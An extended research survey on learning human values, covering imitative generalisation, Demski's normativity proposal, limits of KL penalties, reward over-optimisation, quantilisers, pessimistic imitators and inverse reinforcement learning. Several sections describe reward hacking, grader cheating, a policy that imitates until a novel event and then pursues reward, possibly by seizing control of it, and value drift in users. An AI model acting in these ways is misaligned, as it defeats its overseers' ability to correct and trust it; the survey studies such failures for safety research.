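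The judgments a text produces depend on who reads it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that search for a list of written principles to explain people's choices between pairs of replies. When a language model applied the list, it predicted 64.5% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple majority vote among the same principles agreed with the model in only 73% of cases. Different models also agreed 73% of the time on which reply a given principle favoured, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Rewriting weak principles raised the agreement between model and majority vote to 78%, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

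The reader therefore supplies part of the hypothesis, such as which principle takes priority when two conflict. In Barnes's scheme, the readers are people or models that imitate them, and a poor imitation would reintroduce the network's own bias. Clifford and colleagues also point out that different searches can produce lists that predict equally well but differ substantially in content. Human judgements of plausibility are meant to settle such ties, but these methods chose principles by how well they predicted, so the results are little evidence of how well people would choose.

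Barnes's alternative to plain text is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A blind person could hardly identify a dog by calculating with individual pixels, but could do it using circuits labelled "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat". The labels have to be right, though. Labelling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the training photographs just as well, and people would have to notice that ears and fur contribute nothing to it. About a year after making the proposal, Christiano came to think that z would have to reflect the structure of the trained network itself. Developers would then be trying to understand a network's weights, which is an older project, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether imitative generalisation would reduce to it.

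### How a search can mislead its judges

z might have to be as large as a library to contain more than any one person knows. Nobody could read all of that before judging it, so Christiano suggested that people could rely on debates between AI systems, which would cite only the relevant passages. That may be enough for answering a single question with z, but judging whether all of z is plausible is harder. If a text contains 1,000 independent claims that are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. If the claims are either all true or all false, the chance is 99%. A judge who sees only a few claims at a time can't easily tell which case applies.

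*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show how true statements about small parts can mislead people about the whole. The events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have probability one half. Any two of them occur together with probability one quarter, and so do all three. If "2 or 3" replaces "1 or 4", the probabilities for single events and pairs stay the same, but all three events can never occur together. Values can have the same structure. A reply to someone who asks about their bad poem can be honest and kind (by changing the subject), honest and direct, or kind and direct, but perhaps not all three. A text that promised all three would still pass every check that looked at only two of them at a time.

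Geoffrey Irving showed why dividing a text into independent groups of claims may not help. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through many small changes. Each sentence in the sequence is closely related to the next, but the first and last are unrelated, so there is no natural place to draw a boundary. Irving hoped researchers could work out when judgements about small groups go wrong, and leave a margin of safety.

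Searching makes the problem worse because it favours texts that the judges overrate. Suppose the imitated plausibility scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The most overrated of a million equally good texts will typically score nearly 10 nats too high, equivalent to odds of about 17,000 to 1. Collecting fresh judgements during the search can correct the models' mistakes, but not those of people who find the text convincing.

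### When the best hypothesis leaves people's concepts out

The class of readable texts may also lack a true member. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a later report that Christiano worked on, considers an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Here z is a change people can make to their picture of the world to predict better. Ideally, the change adds detail while keeping familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the picture that predicts best contains neither concept. People who adopted it could predict what the camera would show but couldn't say whether the diamond was still there.

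The same report describes a hypothetical AI that forecasts society using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread. These principles make no reference to any individual's beliefs or preferences. The AI might still predict very well what people will say they want. A value learner that adopted its principles would have a good model of human behaviour, but nothing in the model would obviously correspond to what anyone wants.

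People might recognise the right translation once they had such a model, perhaps after a few years of study instead of the thousands they would have needed to discover it themselves. The report takes this possibility seriously but seeks a method that would work for any model, and concedes that this leads back to the original problem. People could also reject the unfamiliar principles as implausible, and the search would then return a text that they understand better but that predicts less well.

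People who suspect that every text is false could still judge which one is most likely to have the lowest average loss, which is how Bissiri and colleagues interpret a prior. But someone must then choose the loss function, and people may be no better at that than at writing down their values.

### Demski's learner without a gold standard

Demski starts from this difficulty in *Learning Normativity*. By "normativity" he means correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". He thinks that learning the prior from people would solve most of the problem, but that imitating their judgements can't be the final standard because people don't fully endorse their own reactions. In his view, norms come from complex negotiation between people and need not maximise any set of values. If so, there may be no true value hypothesis, which is the strongly 𝓜-open case.

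His model is language learning. Children hear plenty of mistakes, adults can't state all the rules of grammar, and even a competent speaker sometimes misjudges a sentence. Nearly everyone still learns to speak from these sources, which are all informative even though none of them defines correct usage.

A learner in this position should be able to accept feedback without trusting it completely. Suppose a rater thinks a reply was probably unkind. The rater could tell the learner to set the probability of "unkind" to 90% (a Jeffrey update) or to multiply the odds by 9 (virtual evidence). If the learner started at 50%, both give 90%. If it had good reasons for starting at 10%, the Jeffrey update still gives 90%, while virtual evidence gives 50%. Demski prefers virtual evidence because the rater only has to judge the strength of the evidence.

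He also wants the learner to be able to revise its interpretation of feedback. It might learn that a rater's judgments are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". But a learner that can reinterpret feedback this way has no fixed loss to minimise.

Developers who can't write down human values can have a system learn them, but then they must specify how it should learn, and a mistake there can be just as damaging. If they have it learn how to learn as well, the same problem recurs one level up. Demski proposes learning at every level at once. He explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that people can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, so lessons from one level have to carry over to the others. Otherwise the higher levels would stay so uncertain that the system could hardly learn anything at the lower ones.

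People should also be able to criticise how the system thinks, and ordinary Bayesian updating handles this badly. Suppose ten similar hypotheses about how to manipulate users each have 5% of the weight. If a person rules one out, updating rescales all the remaining hypotheses to add up to one, so the combined weight of the other nine rises from 45% to 47.4%. Demski wants the criticism to count against all ten.

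Demski sketches a system built from quantilisers to show that these demands aren't hopeless. A quantiliser ranks the outputs of a distribution that is thought to be safe and picks at random from the top few per cent, so it never relies completely on its ranking. Other quantilisers choose its ranking, safe distribution and percentage, and further quantilisers choose theirs, until another round makes no difference. He admits the design fails some of his own tests. Once feedback has changed the system, the interpretation of that feedback is fixed for good. Harmful elements at the start could also select harmful but innocent-looking successors and then disappear, leaving later feedback nothing to act on.

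Demski stresses that such a system would have to start out benign, because otherwise it could reinterpret people's feedback in harmful ways. An imitation-trained model might provide that starting point even if nobody thought its judgements were correct, as long as its early reinterpretations of feedback were mostly improvements.

### Improvement or drift

If no hypothesis is true, success can't mean finding the true one. *Learning Normativity* offers a fairly clear alternative for language, since people would recognise a system that wrote better than they do by its faultless spelling, clearer arguments and wider knowledge. In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested aiming for a mechanism that nobody can expect to improve on. Demski agreed, explaining that if people could say what a better mechanism would do, they could tell the system, and it would take their advice into account.

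That standard depends on what people are able to say and on what they value by then. A system could meet it by gradually changing its users' values until they had no complaints. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) raises the more general problem that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. *Learning values, or defining them?* argues that it is very hard to make a procedure converge on true values that nobody has defined. Developers should therefore ask whether the procedure itself is a good definition of human values, instead of treating its flaws as errors in measuring something else.

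*value learning in the absence of ground truth* compares Demski's design with two other proposals for acting well when no set of values is correct. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms describe how people reach conventions that could have been different. Richard Pettigrew has a person average the preferences of their past, present and future selves. For example, someone is deciding whether to save 15% or 10% of their income. The future self rates saving 15% at 10 and saving 10% at 4, the present self rates them at 6 and 9, and the past self at 3 and 7. Equal weights favour saving 10%, by 6.7 to 6.3. If the future self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, saving 15% wins by 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew gives reasons for choosing some weights over others, but no hard rule.

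The comparison concludes that neither of these methods pulls values in a good direction. For example, a person whose future values were authoritarian would have to give those values weight now. It rates Demski's design as the most promising, because each round of selection judges the next and should improve it. But every round applies standards inherited from earlier ones. When another round makes no difference, the process has reached a stopping point, though not necessarily a good one. Demski warns that there will be many "crazy" stopping points.

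Suppose a learner's standard is that an assistant should be candid about 30% of poems, and a revision is acceptable by the current standard if it changes that figure by no more than five percentage points. After ten revisions the figure could be 80%. Each revision would be acceptable by the standard it replaced, but the result would be unacceptable by the original one. The sequence of approvals would look the same whether people came to appreciate honest criticism or the learner slowly got them used to it.

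The analogy with language understates this problem. One participant pointed out that languages change, and Demski accepted that the rules people would endorse on reflection would probably allow for it. But people might mind a great deal if a powerful system's values drifted as far as English has since Chaucer, even though few mind the change in English.

People can recognise some improvements without a complete theory of what is right. They can agree that a verdict was entered by mistake or that a rater misunderstood the question, and Demski's proposal is most convincing for errors like these. Slow drift is harder to catch. Developers could compare each new standard with the original as well as with its predecessor, which would have exposed the move from 30% to 80%. They would then have to decide whether the original standard could take precedence over later ones. If it always did, they would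 have fixed the values that Demski wanted to keep open to correction.

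## The view that an optimiser exploits what an imitator cannot rule out

Developers who train a language model on rewards already use a KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed base model. They hope that a policy close to a good imitator of people will behave roughly as people do. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable optimiser can stay close to the imitator and still behave unlike people. A careful imitator has to give some probability to things people would never do, because it can't be sure they wouldn't, and an optimiser can seek out whichever of those earns the most reward.

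### Near the imitator, far from the people

The argument involves three policies. The trusted policy τ is that of the people whose behaviour supplies the data, the base policy β is the model that imitates them, and the proposed policy π is the result of training on rewards. With ordinary distances, if π and τ are each within a mile of β, they are within two miles of each other. KL divergence has no such property. For any ε above zero, however small, it is possible that:

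KL(π ‖ β) ≤ ε and KL(τ ‖ β) ≤ ε, but KL(π ‖ τ) = ∞

In the earlier example, an imitator gives 1% probability to something people never do, such as insulting someone who shows them a poem. A policy that insults 10% of poets is only 0.14 nats from the imitator, and one that insults all of them is 4.6 nats away. A limit on KL(π ‖ τ) would forbid insults altogether, but developers can't compute it because they can only measure divergence from the imitator.

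### A program that switches

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, ξ, whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that predict the next action from the history so far. A program's prior weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction. After the imitator has observed human actions for a while, an optimiser takes over. Its utility function, U, gives each possible history a score between 0 and 1.

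The theorem measures complexity by description length. K(x) is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes x or, if x is an event, recognises it. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. Then for any target v below the highest expected utility the optimiser could achieve, some policy π exceeds the target and satisfies:

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) bits

The constant d covers a search procedure and a few other lines of code. The last term is there because the search takes as input the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history. The divergence on the left covers every action the policy will take after that history.

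To prove this, let s be any program in the imitator's class, and let s′ be a program that runs s until E happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows that policy. The class contains every program, including s′. The extra code in s′ takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound, so the prior weight of s′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s.

Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so watching people before then can't change their relative odds, just as feedback about contracts couldn't separate two hypotheses that differed only about poems. Every program has such a counterpart, so when E first happens, the counterparts together hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the posterior, and all of them now follow π. The imitator therefore gives every future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it. This means the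 log ratio of π's probability to the imitator's is at most Δ bits, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, the switch adds at most 693 nats of divergence, and only once. Over a run of a million tokens, that averages at most about 0.0007 nats per token. A limit of 0.01 nats per token, which a developer might think strict, would allow 10,000 nats over the same run. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total divergence.

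The bound doesn't depend on the amount of imitation data. More data can help only by making simple events less likely to be new, which raises K(E). But the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching time step T is always a new event, and some enormous values of T, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions. An optimiser that can wait can copy the imitator without penalty until such an event occurs, then stop copying it.

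The theorem shows that some policy within a modest KL budget gets nearly the highest possible reward. Whether that is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that an agent acting in the world might maximise it by taking control of the process that assigns it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports this assumption with a different argument. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed reward for outcomes ends in catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical number of bits about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. A KL limit is an attempt to restrict capability in this way, but in Cohen and colleagues' setting it has to be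 fairly tight to have any effect.

Replacing the KL limit with a limit on another measure of distance doesn't automatically help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that when this distance is limited, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of trustworthy people. A limit of 0.01 lets the optimiser move 1% of the probability onto something people never do, which any finite KL limit would prevent if the copy were perfect.

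### The teacher who said nothing

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so in 2024 Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model that was then close to the state of the art. They trained a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The policy's design capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

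With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which let more empty replies fit into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript consisted of empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the policy also shifted toward empty replies but couldn't make every reply empty.

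GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy's KL divergence from the people was larger than its divergence from their imitator, which is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. When they doubled the length of the conversation without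 raising the total budget, the allowance per token halved, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

The experiment did not test one step of the proof, that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. Silence may well have been the best policy for this reward, but that isn't why it is simple. The results support the other steps, that an imitator tends not to rule out simple behaviour and that an optimiser can exploit this. The harm was mild, the judge was a weak model by today's standards, and one of the four 10-nat runs learned so little that the researchers discarded it.

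### How much optimisation a flawed reward can take

Researchers had measured the damage from too much optimisation before anyone proposed this explanation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one, which they called the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. When they sampled n replies and kept the one the small model liked best, the gold score followed:

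gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on samples of up to 1,000 replies (about 6 nats) and then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 (about 10 nats).

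Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward would make the gold score rise more slowly than the small model's score, but it would still rise, so such errors would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues also warned that a very small, well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Cohen and colleagues offer their theorem as one explanation of why such changes are possible.

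More feedback raises the safe budget, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a choice among replies whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt, then:

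gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 1,000 relevant comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, and a KL budget beyond 7.6 nats can't raise the bound. With a million comparisons, the limit is 14.5 nats, so a thousand times as much feedback less than doubles the useful budget and raises the largest possible gain by 38%. Cohen and colleagues' bound likewise hardly improves with more imitation data. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of the same form as the preference-data bound explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

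A reward model's rarest errors can matter more than its typical ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with heavy tails, meaning the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If true utility isn't heavy-tailed, such a policy is hardly more useful than the base model.

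Each row of the next table describes a policy that copies the base model, except that it produces outputs with at least the stated reward more often. This raises its average reward by at least 10.

| Reward sought | How often | KL cost if rewards exceed x with probability 1/x² | KL cost if they exceed x with probability e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

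With the heavy tail, the penalty approaches zero as the policy shifts toward rarer and more extreme outputs, while with the exponential tail it stays the same. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice.

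The two open reward models examined appeared to be light-tailed. A search found token sequences with unusually high scores, but the base model gave them so little probability that using the best one 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the base model and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. Later reward models may have heavier tails.

Capping the reward can prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but not the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, where utility already lies between 0 and 1. Their policy succeeds by finding a plan simple enough that the imitator assigns it non-negligible probability.

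### Penalising rare changes more heavily

KL divergence averages the logarithm of a probability ratio, so a policy can make a very rare output many times more likely with little increase in the divergence, provided the output stays rare. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself and increases more. With the heavy tail, it would be about 100 in both rows of the table. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies it to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and proves that training with this penalty improves the true reward if the flawed reward correlates with the true one under the base policy. In the paper's test environments, this penalty often achieved a higher true reward than a KL penalty did. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation,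 so a less correlated reward needs a stronger penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that limiting the Rényi divergences, a related family, also prevents unbounded inflation of the reward for a broad class of tails.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Demski used in his sketch, limits the ratio directly. A quantiliser samples from the top-scoring fraction q of the base policy's outputs, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy's expected harm is c, the quantiliser's is at most c/q, however wrong the scores are.

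Suppose an imitator gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of the imitator's distribution can raise this at most a hundredfold, to about one in 10²⁹⁹. Its KL divergence from the imitator is 4.6 nats. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could carry out the plan about 0.7% of the time.

The drawback of this safety is that the quantiliser gives excellent rare plans no more help than disastrous ones. The guarantee also weakens if the system quantilises each step separately, because the factor of 100 then applies at every step. After about 150 steps, the combined factor can cancel odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one.

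### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues prefer to change the imitator. They build on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a "pessimistic" imitator that ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator, the person it imitates, by posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the plausible hypotheses gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

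For example, three hypotheses might describe how the demonstrator replies to a poem:

| | Posterior weight | Candid | Gentle | Insulting | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0 | |
| Hypothesis B | 29.9% | 50% | 50% | 0 | |
| Hypothesis C | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 100% | |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | | 35.95% | 63.95% | 0.1% | |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 1% | | 30% | 50% | 0 | 20% |

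An optimiser with a budget of 6.9 nats could turn the ordinary average into a policy that always insults. No finite budget would let it do this to the pessimistic imitator. But with α = 0.05%, the set would include hypothesis C, every minimum would be zero, and the imitator would always ask.

If the true hypothesis has prior weight w and α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never leaves the plausible set. As long as it stays there, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so any policy within the KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

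The imitator needs less help over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking for help at each step is cubed, the sum over all steps has a finite expected value. Their bound on that sum is astronomically large, but in a simulation the imitator asked far less often than the bound allows. A travel agent chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the imitator began with about half a million hypotheses about her choices. It asked for help about 490 times in some 12,000 requests, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

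*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that without some assumption about the demonstrator, an agent either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the demonstrator's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, both the agent's rate of asking and its shortfall relative to the demonstrator can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to environments where some mistakes are permanent, for agents that can transfer what they learn between similar situations.

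### The repair needs a true hypothesis

Cohen and colleagues' negative theorem doesn't depend on misspecification. Even if the imitator's class contains the exact program that describes the people, and that program has most of the posterior, the switching programs still have their share of it. The guarantee for the pessimistic imitator does require the true demonstrator to be in the class.

Suppose the imitator has the three hypotheses from the candid-replies example (fixed rates of 20%, 50% and 80%), and the demonstrator is candid about 90% of contracts and 30% of poems. With equal numbers of contracts and poems and α = 0.001, typically only the 50% hypothesis would remain in the plausible set after about 80 of her choices. The imitator would then stop asking, because there would be no disagreement left between plausible hypotheses. It would give candour about poems a probability of 50%,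 higher than her 30%, so the inequality behind the guarantee would fail. If she were never candid about poems, the imitator would still settle on 50%, and a policy within a finite budget of the imitator could be infinitely far from her.

Its pessimism accounts for disagreement among its hypotheses, but not for errors they all share, such as a missing feature. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that in many settings it isn't feasible to include the true demonstrator in the hypothesis class. They think it plausible that an imitator would still avoid a bad event if the best approximation in the class gives it a low probability, but they don't prove this.

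A class of all programs would make the assumption far safer, but nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator for such a class. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of trained models might be a start. They hesitate to endorse using an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every serious possibility. Networks trained on the same data could easily share a mistake.

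Other researchers apply pessimism to the reward instead, so that the optimiser has less reason to seek unfamiliar outputs. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on such a reward did better without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a setting it describes as a simplified abstraction, that pessimism helps when a system picks the best of several samples. This approach still depends on identifying which outputs the reward is likely to overrate.

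### How far the argument reaches

The most direct objection is that the theorem's imitator doesn't exist. A real network has limited capacity and doesn't reserve some probability for every program that might take over after some new event. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is only a formal version of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and that models may develop the same problem as they reason more carefully. Their experiment gives this reply some support, since Mixtral did assign some probability to a simple, inhuman pattern. The support is limited because that pattern was silence, which is very different from a plan to seize control of a reward.

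A low-KL policy may also exist without training finding it. Ordinary training reinforces outputs the model already produces, and no run will sample an output with a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Training could still reach such a policy in small steps if each step earned more reward, or if the system could plan well enough to work out the strategy itself. Kwa and colleagues note that their worst policies are only some of the many that score well, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Current training runs are short compared with the lifetime the theorem considers. This is less reassuring for agents that work on long tasks, because a per-token KL allowance adds up.

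Cohen and colleagues described the KL penalty as standard in all leading language models, but this is no longer accurate. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that some developers now leave it out when a fixed rule, such as a check of a mathematical answer, supplies the reward. In their experiments, they got better results by replacing the KL penalty with one that steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. They don't show that the new penalty would keep training away from a broad region where the reward is wrong.

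*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows why developers might drop the KL penalty. Without one, a small model trained on programming problems cheated its grader in 49.8% of cases under one prompt. A strong penalty suppressed the cheating but also kept accuracy within three percentage points of the untrained model's. A participant in the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty works mainly at the level of sentences. If so, a model could write natural, well-formed paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating.

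Developers can also correct the reward during training by collecting new human judgements on the current model's outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail if developers label only typical outputs. Suppose an automated judge overrates 1,000 bad outputs that together make up 0.1% of what the base model produces. In the paper's simplified model, even 1.8 million labels on ordinary outputs would leave many of these errors uncorrected. The paper's alternative starts from a model already optimised against the flawed judge and gives extra weight to that model's rarer outputs. Labelling about 20,000 outputs chosen this way would find every error with 95% probability. The method also reduced reward hacking in tests on clinical notes and sycophancy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise finds that a reward that ranks the best 10%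 of replies correctly can work almost as well as a perfect one, even if it misjudges all the others.

This is a good answer to over-optimisation of the kind Gao and colleagues measured, where the bad outputs appear during training and people recognise them. It is a weaker answer to the policy in the theorem, which behaves like the imitator until something new happens. People labelling its behaviour before then would find nothing to correct, and if the change in behaviour removes people's control over the reward, later labels come too late.

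Some readers of Cohen and colleagues' paper object to the goal of staying close to human behaviour. One points out that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people can't. Another argues that judging outcomes generalises further than imitating behaviour. People can tell that a system has won a game of chess or cured malaria, even if it took steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method would limit superhuman ability, and aim only for performance somewhat better than human and not catastrophic. To go further, a system would need some way to tell a strange but good plan from a strange and harmful one, and it can't do that using the probability that a person would have acted that way.

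## Whether predicting people well means having their values right

People may welcome a plan that none of them would have thought of, and they may want to break a habit they repeat every day. A model trained on what people do and write can therefore predict them well and still misjudge what they want. Supporters of using a pretrained model as a prior expect such mistakes to be rare, while critics expect accurate prediction to leave the most important questions about values unanswered. Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

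### Good predictions from wrong values

Training rewards a model for predicting what it can observe, and nobody observes a reward function. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three ways a system can misunderstand a person and so infer the wrong values.

A system may be wrong about a person's options. If it assumes someone could have done something that was impossible for them, it may infer that they wanted to avoid doing it. It may also be wrong about what the person knew. Suppose a woman walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Similarly, if a man keeps forgetting his password, a system that assumes he remembers it might infer that he likes resetting it.

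Long-term plans cause the third kind of mistake. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A hypothesis that includes the goal could predict all 100 correctly, but a few small errors elsewhere would bring it below 99%.

The same thing happens with log loss. If the enjoyment hypothesis assigns 99% probability to each further boring day, its loss over the 100 days is 5.60 nats. If the goal hypothesis is slightly wrong about daily habits and assigns 94% probability to what the person does each day, including the last, its loss is 6.19 nats. After watching ten such people, a learner that began with even odds would favour enjoyment by about 350 to 1. The KL-closest hypothesis has the values wrong, and it will predict that people keep doing the boring task even when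 offered a shortcut to the goal.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that how someone studies depends on what they are studying for, so a hypothesis that includes the goal should predict the details better. They find this reasonable, but note that linguists once expected models with explicit sentence trees to beat models that only tracked the preceding words, and were disappointed. They also point out that records of behaviour are usually short or incomplete. For example, an online log might record a student reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed. The objection is stronger for today's language models, because they are trained on stories, diaries and letters, which often describe a person's plan as well as the tedious work of carrying it out.

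A richer model of human error can also help. In another example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. After six days, a model that assumes optimal choice plus random noise assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort. When she does the task, the estimate returns almost to where it began, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and pleasures. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

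More data would not help with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that always worked. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many imagined situations, but he may be in denial about his health or convinced that he would relapse. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction, which is hard to state as a formal assumption. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning values, though they see some promise in predicting the choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period.

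### Opposite values, identical behaviour

Bob's case is an instance of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that connects a person's values to their choices a "planner". It contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, to set aside the difficulty of collecting data.

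Suppose a traveller takes the fast train on workdays and the slow train at weekends. At least three pairs of reward function and planner fit:

| Person | Workday: fast, slow | Weekend: fast, slow | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the train with the higher value |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the train with the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Fast on workdays and slow at weekends, whatever the values |

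All three travellers make the same choices, but an assistant that booked the fast train for every workday would please the rational one, harm the anti-rational one, and make no difference to the indifferent one.

Adding noise doesn't separate the two hypotheses. Boltzmann-rational choice depends only on β × value, and reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged, so the odds between the hypotheses stay at the prior odds. Learners that infer β from behaviour avoid this problem only if their designers rule out negative β, which is sensible but can't be derived from the choices.

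Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the behaviour could always come from a planner that ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a system then does, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some compatible reward function.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, though it often solves similar ones. A short program can compute the behaviour from any pair that fits it, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The indifferent traveller is almost as simple as the behaviour, since her planner just lists what she does. An account that people would find reasonable also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex. If it takes 100 extra bits, a prior that halves the weight for every bit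 favours the indifferent traveller by about 10³⁰ to 1, and no observation can change those odds. The reasonable account also has an anti-rational counterpart of similar complexity, because reversing the signs takes very little code.

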